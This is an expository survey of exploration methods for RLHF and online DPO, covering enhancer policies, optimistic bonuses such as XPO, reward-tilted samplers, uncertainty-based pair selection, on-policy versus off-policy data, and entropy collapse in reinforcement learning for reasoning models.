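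The proof depends on that choice of $b$. The enhancer could pick $\pi^*$, so the policy it does pick is at least as uncertain, relative to the main agent, as $\pi^*$ is. The main agent can be far from optimal only if its comparison with $\pi^*$ is very uncertain, and in that case the enhancer produces a pair whose label is informative. Each such label reduces the uncertainty, which limits how often this can happen. With 100 features, $\lambda=1$ and no feature difference longer than 1, the uncertainty of a new pair can exceed 0.5 at most about 2,300 times, however long training runs. Eventually there is a round in which even the most uncertain option has little uncertainty, and in that round the main agent must be close to optimal.

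Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of comparisons is about $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the allowed size of the rewards grows. The bound does not require an initial dataset with good coverage. If the developer already has one, the proofs also cover a simpler version that uses the reference model instead of the enhancer. That version assumes the old dataset is about as large as the new one. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic because Meta added 1.4 million new comparisons for Llama 2, almost as many as it had started with.

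The theorem pairs two dissimilar policies because a label gives information only about the difference between two responses. Only the main agent's gap counts, so the enhancer's answers need not be good.

This supports the general idea of a second policy, but the proposal samples both responses from the explorer, whereas Xiong and colleagues always take one from the main agent. In the three-response example, twenty explorer pairs contain about 4.5 comparisons of C with another response. Twenty mixed pairs, with one response from each policy, would contain about 2.6. Mixed pairs take longer to find C, but each label also provides information about text that the deployed policy writes.

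The enhancer is also hard to build, because its uncertainty has a formula for linear features but not for a neural network. Xiong and colleagues list substitutes that developers already use: checkpoints from different stages of training at Anthropic, a different sampling temperature at Meta, and the highest-scoring of several samples. The proof doesn't cover any of these, although choosing the highest-scoring sample became the basis of a practical recipe for online RLHF.

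### Which comparisons carry the most information

How much one label teaches depends on how evenly matched the responses are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a comparison gives about a reward gap $\Delta$ is the slope of the sigmoid at that gap, $\sigma'(\Delta)$. The slope is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and falls quickly as the gap grows:

| Reward gap | How often the better response wins | Comparisons needed to estimate the gap to within 0.1 |
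|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 41,000 |

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for any sampler. The value of a pair is the sigmoid's slope multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the two responses' gradients, which are the directions in which they would change the model. The best pairs are therefore similar in quality but different in content.

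An entropy bonus makes responses differ, but it also weakens the influence of reward on the explorer, so more of its responses are poor. A poor response loses to a good one almost every time, so the developer learns little from the label. An explorer whose responses vary moderately but are still competent could be much more useful than one whose responses vary widely.

The same slope affects how DPO learns. For each pair, the size of DPO's correction is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)$, the difference between the true preference probability and the one that the policy implies. When the two gaps are close, this is roughly the error in the gap times the slope. DPO therefore corrects errors slowly on lopsided pairs. One remedy is to sample each pair in proportion to the inverse of the slope, so that the two factors cancel. The inverse has a convenient form:

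$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$$

The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the same base distribution. The two exponentials together correspond to drawing one response from a version of that distribution tilted towards high reward and the other from a version tilted towards low reward. A suitable mixture of the two procedures gives every pair the right weight.

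Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a mixed sampler can converge much faster than uniform sampling. They study a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. If the sampler draws both responses uniformly from all possible responses, the error in any reward gap after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. With their mixed sampler, it is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. They also construct a problem with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot match the faster rate.

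Uniform sampling is the most varied sampler, with the highest possible entropy, yet it converges more slowly here than the mixed samplers. But this is weak evidence about exploration, because exact gradients already include every pair. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers reduce the error to at most 14 times the noise level, provided the noise is below 1/576. They do not prove that uniform sampling does worse with noisy gradients.

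A language model cannot sample uniformly from all texts, so the practical version draws about half of its pairs from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. For the rest, it draws one response in proportion to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$ and the other in proportion to $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$. The first distribution exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second is halfway between the current policy and the reference model. This requires no third network, because the developer can combine the two models' next-token scores while generating.

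Feng and colleagues derive a similar sampler differently, by asking when a step of DPO moves the policy in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Their theoretical sampler achieves this up to a second-order error, whereas ordinary sampling from the current policy does not, because the sigmoid distorts the correction. When the number of comparisons is very large, their sampler also gives the smallest statistical errors in the directions where $J$ is most sensitive. In practice, PILAF draws half of its pairs from the current policy. Each remaining pair combines a response from $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\beta}$, slightly beyond the current policy, with one from $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}$, slightly back towards the reference model.

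Neither sampler would find C quickly. When the early reward model wrongly scores C at 0, the deployed policy gives it 2.4 times in a million. PILAF's step back towards the reference model raises that to 6.5 in a million. The larger step by Shi and colleagues raises it to one in 2,800, about 150 times the deployed policy's rate but far below the reference model's one in twenty. The theorems are about learning efficiently from responses that the policy already gives reasonably often, so a sampler can be optimal in that sense and still almost never show people an answer like C.

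Both papers tested their samplers on language models, with a reward model in place of human raters. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with $\beta=0.1$. When they collected labels in large batches, PILAF ended with an average reward of -9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with -10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. It reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. When they collected new labels at every step, the rewards were almost equal (-4.88 and -4.96), but PILAF again stayed closer to the reference model. Generating its pairs takes about one and a half times as much computation.

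The gains in the other paper are smaller. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the policy that Shi and colleagues trained beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for a policy trained by sampling both responses from the current policy. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Each paper used one reward model both to label the training pairs and to score the results, so a policy that exploited that model's mistakes would have scored well.

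### Optimism inside the deployed policy

Another line of work leaves out the enhancer and makes the deployed policy itself seek out responses that might be good. The algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, called XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\kappa\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Each $\tilde y_i$ is a response sampled from the reference model, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the term. Training minimises the sum, so it lowers the probability of the reference model's responses.

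It is not obvious why this should count as optimism. Substituting $\log\pi=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta-\log Z$ from the earlier derivation shows that minimising the average of $\log\pi(\tilde y)$ is the same as maximising

$$\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(y)].$$

The first part is the best value of the KL-penalised objective if $r$ is right, and the second is the reference model's average reward. The difference is how much training could gain. Among the rewards that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore picks one for which this gain is large. If the gain is real, the policy improves. Otherwise, new labels correct the overestimate as they would any other.

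The paper also proves that online DPO without such a term can fail. It constructs a problem with two responses in which the reference model rarely gives the better one. When both samples come from the current policy, there is a constant probability that every policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons. This number falls from about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$ to about six at $\beta=0.05$, and the theorem does not apply at $\beta=0.1$, a common value in experiments. But $\beta$ matters only relative to the size of the rewards, so a large reward range with a moderate $\beta$ can create the same difficulty.

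XPO's guarantee replaces the reference model's coverage with a weaker requirement called coverability. Ordinary coverage measures how many times more often a candidate policy could give some response than the reference model does. If the reference model gives response C once in a million times, that ratio can approach a million. Coverability is the same measure with the best possible data distribution in place of the reference model. With three responses, a sampler that gives each a third of the time keeps the ratio at or below three, so coverability is at most three whatever the reference model does. XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to coverability and to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

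The guarantee holds only if the developer finds the exact minimum of the new loss, and the three-response example shows why that could be hard. If A and B stay at a reward of 1 and only C's reward varies, the promised gain is 0.045 when C's reward is 0, zero when it is 1, and 0.65 when it is 2. The bonus is therefore largest on the side where C is excellent, as the theory requires. But gradient training that starts from the mistaken value of 0 would have to pass through the dip at 1, and the bonus pushes the estimate down, away from 1. More generally, the bonus raises a response's estimated reward only if the policy already gives that response more often than the reference model does.

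A simpler bonus has a related problem. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the earlier optimistic methods in essence reward the best achievable objective, which for one prompt is $\beta\log Z$. Its slope with respect to $r(y)$ is $\pi^*(y)$. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, the bonus pushes up A's reward with a strength of 0.70 and C's with a strength of 0.05. The KL penalty therefore makes a bonus meant for unfamiliar responses initially promote the most familiar ones. The exact optimum can still be a good exploratory policy, even if the first gradient steps towards it reinforce familiar responses.

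Besides its bonus, XPO has a second source of exploration that the name "one-line change" doesn't cover. It takes one response of each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model. The paper says that taking both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. In the three-response example, the reference model's samples could correct C's reward without any bonus.

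In the paper's preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. Feng and colleagues later included XPO's sampling and loss among their baselines. On the KL-penalised objective, it came second to PILAF when labels arrived in large batches (-12.80 against -12.30), but last of four methods when labels arrived at every step (-8.96 against -6.42). Ordinary sampling scored -13.68 and -7.11 in the two settings.

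XPO's bound still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. As the policy improves, it beats the reference model almost every time, so the labels stop distinguishing a good response from a better one (see the table of reward gaps). *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* presents an algorithm called SE-POPO, which bases its bonus on the policy's predicted win rate instead of its predicted reward. SE-POPO also trains in intervals, and after each one it replaces the policy that supplies the other response with the policy that interval produced.

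If a response $y$ is at most one point better than the response $y'$ it is compared with, people choose $y$ at most 73% of the time, so a better response can still win noticeably more often. The paper's proof uses this to show that $y$'s shortfall in reward, compared with the best response, is then at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate against $y'$, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. As long as the comparison policy improves enough to maintain the one-point condition, the number of labels grows only polynomially with the range. In experiments, the algorithm needed fewer samples than methods with and without exploration bonuses.

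SE-POPO's comparison policy is a recent, strong policy chosen to be hard to beat, which makes it almost the opposite of an entropy-seeking explorer. If an explorer's responses are much worse than the deployed policy's, pairing them produces the uninformative comparisons that SE-POPO avoids.

### When the reference model explores enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* removes both the enhancer and the bonus. In each round, the developer fits a reward to the labels, takes the optimal policy for that reward, and compares a response from that policy with one from the reference model. Regret still grows only like $\log T$. The same rate holds for preferences that no hidden score can explain, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

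This would be impossible in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a greedy learner can settle on a mediocre action and never try the best one. Here, the KL penalty limits how far any optimal policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference model does. With $\beta=0.1$, the upper factor is about 22,000. A response that the reference model gives once in a million times can therefore make up at most 2.2% of the optimal policy's output, so failing to discover it does little harm. Sampling from the reference model alone will eventually produce the responses that matter more.

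But "eventually" can mean a very long time. The regret bound contains the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$. The paper's version for fixed datasets assumes that the data cover the pairs that the reference model would produce. Its bound for Bradley-Terry preferences includes the factor $(6/\beta)\,e^{1+2/\beta}$, which is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and 79 billion at $\beta=0.1$. These are upper limits, and real training may need far less, but a bound that large gives a developer no reassurance.

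The simulations use six possible responses and $\beta=1$, where every optimal policy stays within a factor of 2.7 of the reference model, so they do not test the difficult case. Greedy and optimistic sampling accumulated regret at similar rates, though greedy sampling accumulated slightly more.

The greedy result and XPO's negative result are compatible. Exploring beyond the reference model helps when that model rarely gives the best response and the penalty is weak enough, relative to the rewards, for the optimal policy to give it often. The three-response example can show both situations. If the reference model gives C 5% of the time, it supplies C once on average across the greedy scheme's twenty pairs, while the explorer's pairs compare C with another response 4.5 times on average. The explorer is faster, but the greedy scheme also works, without any deliberate exploration.

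If the reference model gives C only once in ten thousand samples and everything else is unchanged, the optimal policy still gives C about 69% of the time. The greedy scheme would need about 500 batches of twenty pairs to sample C once. An explorer with $\alpha=0.9$ would give C about 7% of the time and compare it with another response two or three times per batch. This is the strongest theoretical case for an entropy-seeking explorer, but it relies on there being only three responses. In long texts, a bonus this large makes the explorer write mostly nonsense.

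### Uncertainty is not entropy

None of these theorems uses an entropy bonus, and the uncertainty in the enhancer's objective is different from entropy. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old, the deployed policy gives a definition, and the only unknown is how much people like a story. An explorer that picks evenly among a hundred phrasings of the same definition has an entropy of 4.6 nats, but comparing its responses with the deployed policy's provides no information about stories. Every comparison provides that information if an enhancer always tells the same story, even though its entropy is zero.

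The enhancer also gains less from telling stories the more often people compare a story with a definition, whereas an entropy bonus with a fixed weight stays the same however many labels people have given. Xiong and colleagues limit the enhancer's distance partly so that the enhancer, too, converges to the optimal policy. A developer who used entropy would have to lower $\alpha$ over time to get a similar effect, and would have to choose the schedule without help from these proofs.

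Entropy is still attractive because a developer can compute it from the model's own probabilities, while uncertainty about human preferences must be estimated, for example from the disagreement among several reward models. Entropy works as a substitute to the extent that sampling with higher entropy adds responses that differ in ways people care about and have not yet judged. This depends on the model and the prompts, so only experiments can show how well the substitute works.

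The theorems measure success by reward, usually minus the KL penalty. Better sampling brings the deployed policy to the optimum of this objective with fewer labels, but the optimal policy can be narrow and overconfident. None of these bounds limits the policy's calibration error or guarantees any diversity in its responses.

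## Experiments that vary who samples the preference pairs

Anthropic began pairing responses from different training checkpoints in 2022, before the proofs about an enhancer appeared. Dong and colleagues also describe this practice. An earlier checkpoint has moved less far from the reference model, so it can still produce responses that the latest one almost never produces. The developer only has to save a copy of the earlier checkpoint, with no extra training.

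Later studies tested different ways of choosing the responses. They used reward models instead of human raters, so their results measure how well a policy learns another model's preferences.

### The best and worst of eight

As a practical substitute for the enhancer, Dong and colleagues made the two responses in each pair as different in estimated quality as possible. They started from a LLaMA-3-8B model they had fine-tuned themselves and ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, the current policy generated eight responses, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature brings the next-token probabilities closer together, which makes the text more random. A reward model ranked the eight responses, and the best and worst became the winner and loser of a pair for DPO.

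On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, the online procedure raised the length-adjusted win rate from 10.2% before RLHF to 31.3%. Offline DPO reached 22.5%. No run paired the eight responses at random, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the choice of pairs and how much from collecting new data in every round. The reward model used as the labeller mattered at least as much as either factor. With a different reward model, the same online procedure reached only 20.7%, less than offline DPO.

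Picking the best of eight samples also explores very little, because it can select a response at most eight times as often as the policy samples it. In the three-response example, the deployed policy samples C 2.4 times in a million, so best-of-eight could select C at most about 19 times in a million.

Because the same reward model both ranks and labels the responses, the experiment also doesn't test whether the method can correct underestimated rewards, which is the main reason for wanting an explorer. Suppose C does turn up among the eight, but the reward model wrongly scores it at 0. The ranking makes C the loser, and DPO lowers its probability further. If people did the labelling, the same selection rule would show them C next to the response the reward model scored highest, and they would expose the mistake.

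### Randomness against measured uncertainty

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of random variety with measured uncertainty. For each prompt, Google's small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's preference data replaced the human rater and scored both responses. The winner was then drawn at random, with probabilities computed from the scores by the Bradley-Terry model.

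The learning system updated its own, smaller reward model after every 32 choices, but Gemini Nano never changed. To test a rule, the researchers had Nano write many responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and, for each prompt, kept the response that the learned reward model scored highest. They measured how often the simulated rater would prefer that response to an ordinary Nano response.

Two of the rules need an estimate of uncertainty, which comes from an epistemic neural network. This is a reward model with an extra input, and each value of that input gives a somewhat different reward function. The functions agree about responses similar to those in the data and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The study compared four rules:

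- Passive sampling takes two different responses from the model and ignores all earlier labels.
- Boltzmann sampling draws two of the 100 candidates with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ a temperature.
- Infomax considers every possible pair, predicts the chance of one response beating the other under many of the reward functions, and picks the pair for which these predictions vary most.
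- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward function at random and takes the response that scores highest under it. It then draws further functions until one of them favours a different response, and compares the two.

Boltzmann sampling is the closest of the four to an entropy-seeking explorer. With many candidates, it samples responses roughly in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$, where the reference model is Nano. The explorer's optimum has the same reward term when $\alpha+\beta=\tau$, but it also flattens the reference model's probabilities. Boltzmann sampling doesn't flatten them, so it avoids producing many senseless tokens. It also can't become more varied than the reference model, because raising $\tau$ only returns it to passive sampling.

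Boltzmann sampling uses only a response's average score, so it ignores how much the reward functions differ. Suppose five reward functions all score response A at 1 and response D at 0. Four score response C at -0.5 and one scores it at 2, so C's average is also 0. Boltzmann sampling picks C and D equally often, although D's quality is settled and C might be the best response. Double Thompson sampling favors C over D because one of the five functions scores C highest and none scores D highest. Infomax also favors comparing A with C rather than with D, because C's predicted chance of beating A is 18% under four functions and 73% under the other, while D's is 27% under all five.

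In experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer comparisons than passive sampling. It also beat Boltzmann sampling, the best of the many rules they tried that used a single reward estimate. They suggest that infomax did worse than double Thompson sampling because it can use labels to find out exactly how bad a response is when earlier labels have already shown it to be a poor choice.

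Selecting pairs by estimated uncertainty gave more useful pairs than reward-weighted random selection, which is evidence against using entropy to guide exploration. But the same fixed model wrote the responses for every selection rule, so the study tested pair selection and not a separate sampler. A response that Nano gives once in a thousand times has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 candidates. An explorer might still help by adding such responses to the pool, where uncertainty estimates could be used to select which ones people judge.

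*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applies Thompson sampling in a fully online loop. It combines an epistemic reward model with policy-guided search and reports positive results.

### Twenty thousand choices instead of two hundred thousand

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), three of whom had worked on the earlier Nano study, trained the language model along with the reward model. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. The choices again came from a simulator, this time a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

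Their best algorithm works in batches of 64 prompts:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, choosing every token from the five most probable ones.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs. The algorithm picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble.
3. The simulator chooses between the two responses.
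4. The choices update the main reward model and then each network in the ensemble.
5. The updated reward model trains the policy on the responses to these prompts, and also on responses to 64 further prompts for which the simulator makes no choices.

Step 2 uses the infomax rule, even though double Thompson sampling had outperformed it in the earlier study. Each network in the ensemble is paired with a fixed, randomly initialized network to keep the ensemble's predictions from converging too early. Each ensemble member's reward is the sum of the two networks' outputs.

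For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the policy update in step 5 follows

$$\Big(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

together with a KL penalty. Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ wins, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the paper calls an "affirmative nudge". If $y$ wins 80% of the time, its signal is $0.3+\epsilon$, and the signal for $y'$ is $-0.3+\epsilon$. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, but the policy then ended up with a lower win rate.

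The comparison included three other algorithms. Offline RLHF collects all its choices from the initial model. Periodic RLHF collects from a new policy after every 25,600 choices and retrains from the start on all the choices collected so far. Online RLHF updates after every batch, like the best algorithm, but picks two of the sixteen responses at random.

The algorithm with the uncertainty rule needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Part of that tenfold reduction comes from collecting data online and from the nudge, both of which the online baseline also uses. Comparing the algorithm with that baseline therefore isolates the uncertainty rule much better, and Asghari and colleagues report a large gain there too. The reward model's final layers also differ, but a larger final network did not help the other algorithms. Both online runs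 sampled from the policy being trained, so the comparison does not test a separate exploration policy.

The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at one million choices. Nobody has measured this, because offline RLHF would need a billion choices to confirm it, 5,000 times as many as the researchers had. The projection fits each learning curve with

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b},$$

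where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring algorithm as for offline RLHF. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the same calculation would give a saving of about 70 times. Small changes in the fit therefore make a huge difference to the headline number.

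The paper's examples of selected pairs show how the ensemble distinguishes differences in substance from differences in wording, which entropy cannot do. In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair among the sixteen responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while in the most informative pair one response answers positive and the other neutral.

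The team also tried updating the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, but could not make this competitive. This result favours training the deployed policy with a reward model over using DPO, which can learn only from labelled pairs.

### Mixing in responses from other models

The explorer proposal also depends on whether a model learns well from text that another model wrote. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the algorithm (DPO) and the number of pairs fixed and varied only the source of the responses. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with answers from many models, including GPT-4. Each model generated all of its on-policy responses before DPO training began. A reward model with 27 billion parameters labelled all the pairs.

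Whether on-policy or off-policy pairs worked better depended on the task. For the Llama model, on-policy pairs gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate on mathematics (by 5.7 percentage points) and coding (by 7.0), while off-policy pairs did better on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Taking half the data from each source worked best overall. With UltraFeedback, the mixture gave Llama a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for on-policy pairs and 27.9% for off-policy pairs. The corresponding figures for Tulu were 20.6%, 15.2% and 14.2%. The mixture also beat the reward-tilted sampler by Shi and colleagues, which reached 27.8% with Llama and 17.3% with Tulu.

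Li and Khashabi suspected that the off-policy responses helped because they were more varied, so they tried to get the same variety from the Llama model alone by raising its temperature or repeatedly asking it for a different response. For each prompt, they took four responses and trained on the best and the worst.

| Source of the training pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average over eight other benchmarks | Average reward of the responses |
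|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.4% | 60.9 | |
| Llama at temperature 1 | 26.9% | 60.2 | -9.4 |
| Llama at temperature 2 | 26.8% | 59.4 | -10.6 |
| Llama at temperature 3 | 26.2% | 58.8 | -10.8 |
| Llama, prompted for variety | 21.4% | 58.3 | -10.8 |
| Half Llama, half UltraFeedback | 29.4% | 63.1 | -3.4 |

The extra variety lowered the quality of the responses, and the trained model did worse. When the pairs came from prompting for variety, the model's win rate fell below what it had been before any preference training. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate much less, by under one point.

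The temperature-2 experiment is the closest these studies come to testing an entropy bonus on preference data. Sampling at temperature 2 takes the square root of each next-token probability and rescales them to sum to one. In the explorer's formula, setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ applies the same square root to the reference model's probabilities of whole responses. But the explorer's objective also includes the reward, which would filter out some of the poor responses that a high temperature lets through. The experiment therefore shows the harm from flattening alone, and an explorer trained with an entropy bonus could do better.

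The mixture's success is also weaker evidence for a separate explorer than it seems. Its responses had a far higher average reward than Llama's own, and some came from much stronger models, so the learner may have benefited from their quality rather than their variety. An explorer copied from the reference model could not draw on a stronger model. When Li and Khashabi filtered the UltraFeedback pairs by several criteria, selecting for quality worked better than selecting for dissimilar responses in nearly every setting. Mixing only the top 40% by reward with an equal amount of on-policy data improved the results further.

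### Variety early, quality later

Whether variety helps may depend on how far training has progressed. In *SIMPLEMIX* every model trained for a single pass over the data, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained in two rounds and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. They used UltraFeedback's prompts, with 61,135 pairs per round. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. Llama-3-8B had already been through RLHF, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 had only learned from example conversations. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, adjusted for length:

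| Source of the pairs in each round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models (one round) | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses (one round) | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models, then other models | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

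Llama gained most from its own responses in both rounds, while Phi-2 did best with other models' responses throughout. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses in the first round and much more from its own in the second. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse data to learn what people prefer, then high-quality data to refine its answers.

To separate the effect of diversity from that of who wrote the responses, one experiment trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama had written. These were off-policy for Zephyr, but less diverse and of higher quality than the UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, UltraFeedback raised Zephyr's win rate by 12.7 points, the Llama pairs by 5.4, and Zephyr's own responses by 5.6. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, another pass over UltraFeedback added only 3.0 points, while the Llama pairs added 8.6 and Zephyr's own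 responses 12.5.

This is better evidence for variety than the *SIMPLEMIX* mixture, because the less diverse pairs did worse in the first round despite their higher quality. But the measure of diversity is crude, since it is only the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the two responses in a pair. Two different stories of equal probability would count as identical, while a long response and a short one with the same message could count as very different. UltraFeedback also pairs responses from strong models with responses from weak ones, whereas both responses in a Llama pair come from the same model. UltraFeedback's advantage in the first round could come from this clearer contrast between good and bad answers.

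The researchers also propose a test for choosing which kind of data to train a model on. A preference model compares the current policy's responses with those in the off-policy dataset, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. It identified the better data in most of the experiments, including those on two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. It was wrong for Zephyr after one round of training on the model's own responses. The test favoured another such round, but training on UltraFeedback gave the larger gain.

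Sun and colleagues describe the early stage as needing diversity, but their test only measures which source gives better responses. Under that test, the explorer proposal would use the explorer's pairs only while they were better than the deployed policy's. An explorer with a large entropy bonus would probably fail from the start, even if a few of its responses were valuable discoveries.

The results still give a practical reason to lower the explorer's bonus over successive rounds. Sun and colleagues tested only a complete switch between the two kinds of data from one round to the next, and they leave gradual mixing to future work.

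### Gains in win rate, with calibration and diversity unmeasured

None of these studies reports whether a better sampler makes the deployed policy better calibrated. Dong and colleagues cite loss of calibration as a known risk of RLHF and a reason for running six academic benchmarks, but they report only benchmark scores. Their online model scored 65.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 64.7% before RLHF. These scores don't measure confidence, and a model can answer more questions correctly while becoming more overconfident in its wrong answers.

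They could have measured calibration with little extra work, because a researcher can read off the probability a model gives each option of a multiple-choice question. Li and Khashabi also ran MMLU, so the same measurement would show whether their mixture of responses changed calibration along with accuracy.

The studies pay slightly more attention to diversity, but only in the training data. Sun and colleagues measure it in the pairs they use for DPO, and Li and Khashabi vary it by changing the temperature and prompts. Neither study reports how much the trained model's responses to the same prompt differ from one another.

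In the largest experiment, Asghari and colleagues test each policy by always taking its most probable next token, which gives one response per prompt, so the results don't measure diversity. A policy that gives that token 51% probability gets the same win rate as one that gives it 99.9%. Their training may well narrow the policy. The nudge makes sampled responses slightly more likely even when the reward model has no preference, and every sampled token comes from the top five, so probability tends to move away from all other tokens. The KL penalty offers limited protection because it keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions instead of the original reference model, and if the policy narrows slowly, that average narrows too.

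## Experiments with an entropy bonus in a single policy

If training with an entropy bonus damages the explorer, people will have to compare worse responses. Most experiments with such bonuses train a single policy that both samples the data and serves as the final product. They cannot show whether using separate policies for these two jobs helps, but they show what kind of text an explorer trained with an entropy bonus is likely to produce.

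### Why entropy falls as reward rises

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied what happens in RLVR when nothing holds entropy up. They trained eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the policies had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in test score. The score $R$ and the entropy $H$ followed a simple curve:

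$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

With $a$ and $b$ fitted to the first 36 updates, the curve predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. The curve reaches $b-a$ when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues interpret this value as a ceiling, because the policy gains reward by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left.

They also derive why entropy falls. Let $z_a$ be the logit of token $a$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For a small update,

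$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big),$$

and policy-gradient methods change each logit roughly in proportion to the token's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the policy gives one token 80% of the time and another 20%. If the common token earns a reward of 1 and the rare one earns 0, their advantages are 0.2 and -0.8. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.22, so entropy falls. If only the rare token earns the reward, the covariance is -0.22 and entropy rises. In the experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because most rewards went to things the policy already tended to do. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that it goes along with worse calibration.

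*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that Cui and colleagues got the same accuracy on some mathematics tasks whatever the size of a plain entropy bonus. Two narrower methods worked better. Clip-Cov excludes a small fraction of the high-covariance tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for running these methods, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model, but only from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

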